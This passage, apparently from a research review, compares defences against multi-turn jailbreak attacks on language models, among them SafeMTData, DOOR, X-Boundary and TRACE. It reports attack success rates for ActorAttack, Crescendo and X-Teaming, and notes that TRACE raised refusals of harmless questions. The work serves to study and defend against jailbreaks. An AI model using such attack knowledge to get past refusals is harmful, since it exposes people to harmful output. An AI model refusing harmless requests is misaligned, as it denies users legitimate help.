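SafeMTData protects best against ActorAttack, MUSE-D does far better against MUSE-A than against the other two attacks, and the turn-aware data protect best against the attack that produced them. The attacks had at most five turns by default, so differences in length explain little of this pattern. Training on one family of attacks still helped against the others, often substantially. For example, SafeMTData cut the success rate of the new attack from 87.8% to 28.3%. But a model that had only learned to refuse in multi-turn contexts should have done about equally well against all three.

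Training on conversations can also weaken refusal of single prompts. After training on SafeMTData, the success rate of plain harmful requests more than doubled, and disguised ones also worked slightly more often. The length explanation doesn't account for this, since ordinary safety training covers single prompts best. Further fine-tuning on a narrow set of dialogues may have eroded what the model had already learned. The turn-aware data avoided this problem, and He and colleagues say the data also avoided unnecessary refusals. But their comparison didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the only evidence about side effects comes from the mathematics score and two other ability tests.

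The turn-by-turn analysis seems to have added little protection. A version without the latent-risk examples did almost as well on the multi-turn attacks, with differences of at most three requests out of 159. The examples did help on graduate-level science questions, where the model scored 35.6% with them and 32.0% without.

Success rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable. After Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on SafeMTData, ActorAttack succeeded against it 21% of the time in Lu and colleagues' tests and 3% in He and colleagues' tests.

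### A different objective for single exchanges

Other teams have kept the training data short and changed what the model learns from each example. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a safe and a harmful answer to the same request and trains the model to widen the gap between their probabilities. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this stops teaching refusal too early. Let r_s be the probability of the safe answer divided by its probability before training, and r_h the same ratio for the harmful answer. The strength of DPO's push toward the safe answer is then

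r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

where β is a setting. With β = 1, suppose the safe answer has become ten times as likely and the harmful one a tenth as likely. The push has fallen to 0.1/10.1, or about 1% of its maximum, even if the safe answer is still improbable in absolute terms.

Their alternative, DOOR, trains the two halves separately. One half raises the probability of the refusal at full strength throughout training and, like DeRTa, trains the model to switch to refusing after it has begun to comply. The other half lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A variant called W-DOOR puts more weight on the words that matter most to a refusal.

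The training used single requests with sequences capped at 512 tokens, less than a page and a half of text. Zhao and colleagues tested the models on conversations that Crescendo had generated, so the test differed from the training in the number of turns and the type of attack. They report better resistance to both multi-turn and single-prompt attacks.

The gain has not held up well in a later test by another team. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, retrained DOOR, W-DOOR and other methods on the same 400 single exchanges and tested them against seven multi-turn attacks. This defence, from October 2026, is unrelated to He and colleagues' May attack of the same name. Its lead author, Fengpeng Li, is not part of the Scale AI team that ran the human red-teaming study.

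The October method changes the objective in three ways. The first concerns which words of a refusal the model should learn most strongly. For each word j, the researchers compare the original model with a public copy from which the tendency to refuse has been removed:

r_j = log p_original(word j) − log p_copy(word j)

A high r_j marks a word that is typical of refusing. In "I cannot help", that is probably "cannot", although the model has to start with "I". The method therefore adds a share of the later scores to each earlier word:

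G_j = r_j + λ · G_{j+1}

For example, if "I" has an invented score of 1, "cannot" has an invented score of 1.5, the rest are ignored, and λ is 0.5, then "I" gets 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 and "cannot" gets 1.5, so the opening of the refusal now carries more weight.

The second change lowers the probability of harmful text only at selected positions, and covers likely alternative words as well as the word in the training example. The third penalizes large training steps, to preserve general ability without adding harmless training data.

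The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven multi-turn attacks. Every method used the same 400 single exchanges.

| Training method | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| DPO | 59% | 59% | 55% |
| DOOR | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| W-DOOR | 53% | 59% | 50% |
| X-Boundary | 57% | 61% | 53% |
| TRACE (October 2026) | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Most methods barely transferred to conversations, and several made Llama slightly easier to attack. TRACE halved the attack success rate on all three models without any multi-turn training. On Llama, it cut the success rate from 68% to 23% in one of the seven tests, which replays conversations by Scale AI's red-teamers.

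All the test conversations had more turns than the training examples, and the training data came from none of the seven attack families. This makes it the cleanest transfer test in the group, and its result counts against the strict length explanation. Length may still play a weaker role, because more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. X-Teaming, the most effective attack, succeeded 54% of the time on average across the five models tested.

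TRACE also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a gentler setting, the rate was 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%. The average attack success rate at that setting was 31%, compared with 59% for W-DOOR, so extra caution can't explain most of TRACE's advantage over W-DOOR. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 1.2 points.

Repeated figures in the results are a reason to wait for a replication. In the table for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 27B, the original model's seven success rates match Llama 3.1 8B's to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error. A few of the comparison methods' figures also repeat from one model to another.

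The results also depend heavily on the settings. On Llama, the average attack success rate was 44% with λ at 0, 27% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.9. Fengpeng Li and colleagues explored these settings on Llama using the same kind of multi-turn attacks they report, so the Llama result may look better than it should. The gains on the other models, which used similar settings, are more convincing.

The team also offers a theory of when training on single exchanges should carry over. It bounds the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation by

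[1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the risk the original model would pose in the conversations the trained model has. ρ, the covered share, is the fraction of that risk in situations whose harmful intent matches some training example. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful words in the matching examples. ε is how much the risk can differ between a conversation and the single request that shares its intent. L is any new risk the training created elsewhere.

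With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the bracket is about 0.49, so the bound is about half of B. If ε rises to 1, the bracket is 1 and there is no guarantee, however many situations the training covered.

The number of turns doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect ρ, ε and L. According to the length explanation, ε grows as a conversation gets longer, even if the content stays innocuous and the intent is the same. Researchers could test that by measuring ε at different depths. An acknowledged limitation of the bound is that B describes the original model in the trained model's conversations, so a bound below B does not prove that the trained model is safer than the original was in its own conversations.

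X-Boundary appears in both groups of experiments, so its results give a rough idea of how much the data matter. With SafeMTData included, it cut ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. With only the 400 single exchanges, it barely changed the rate on Llama 3.1 8B, from 58.2% to 57.3%. The October TRACE, with the same 400 exchanges, cut that rate to 22.1%. The data and the objective can each make a large difference, although two teams ran these tests on different versions of Llama, and the 400 exchanges were far fewer than the data Lu and colleagues used.
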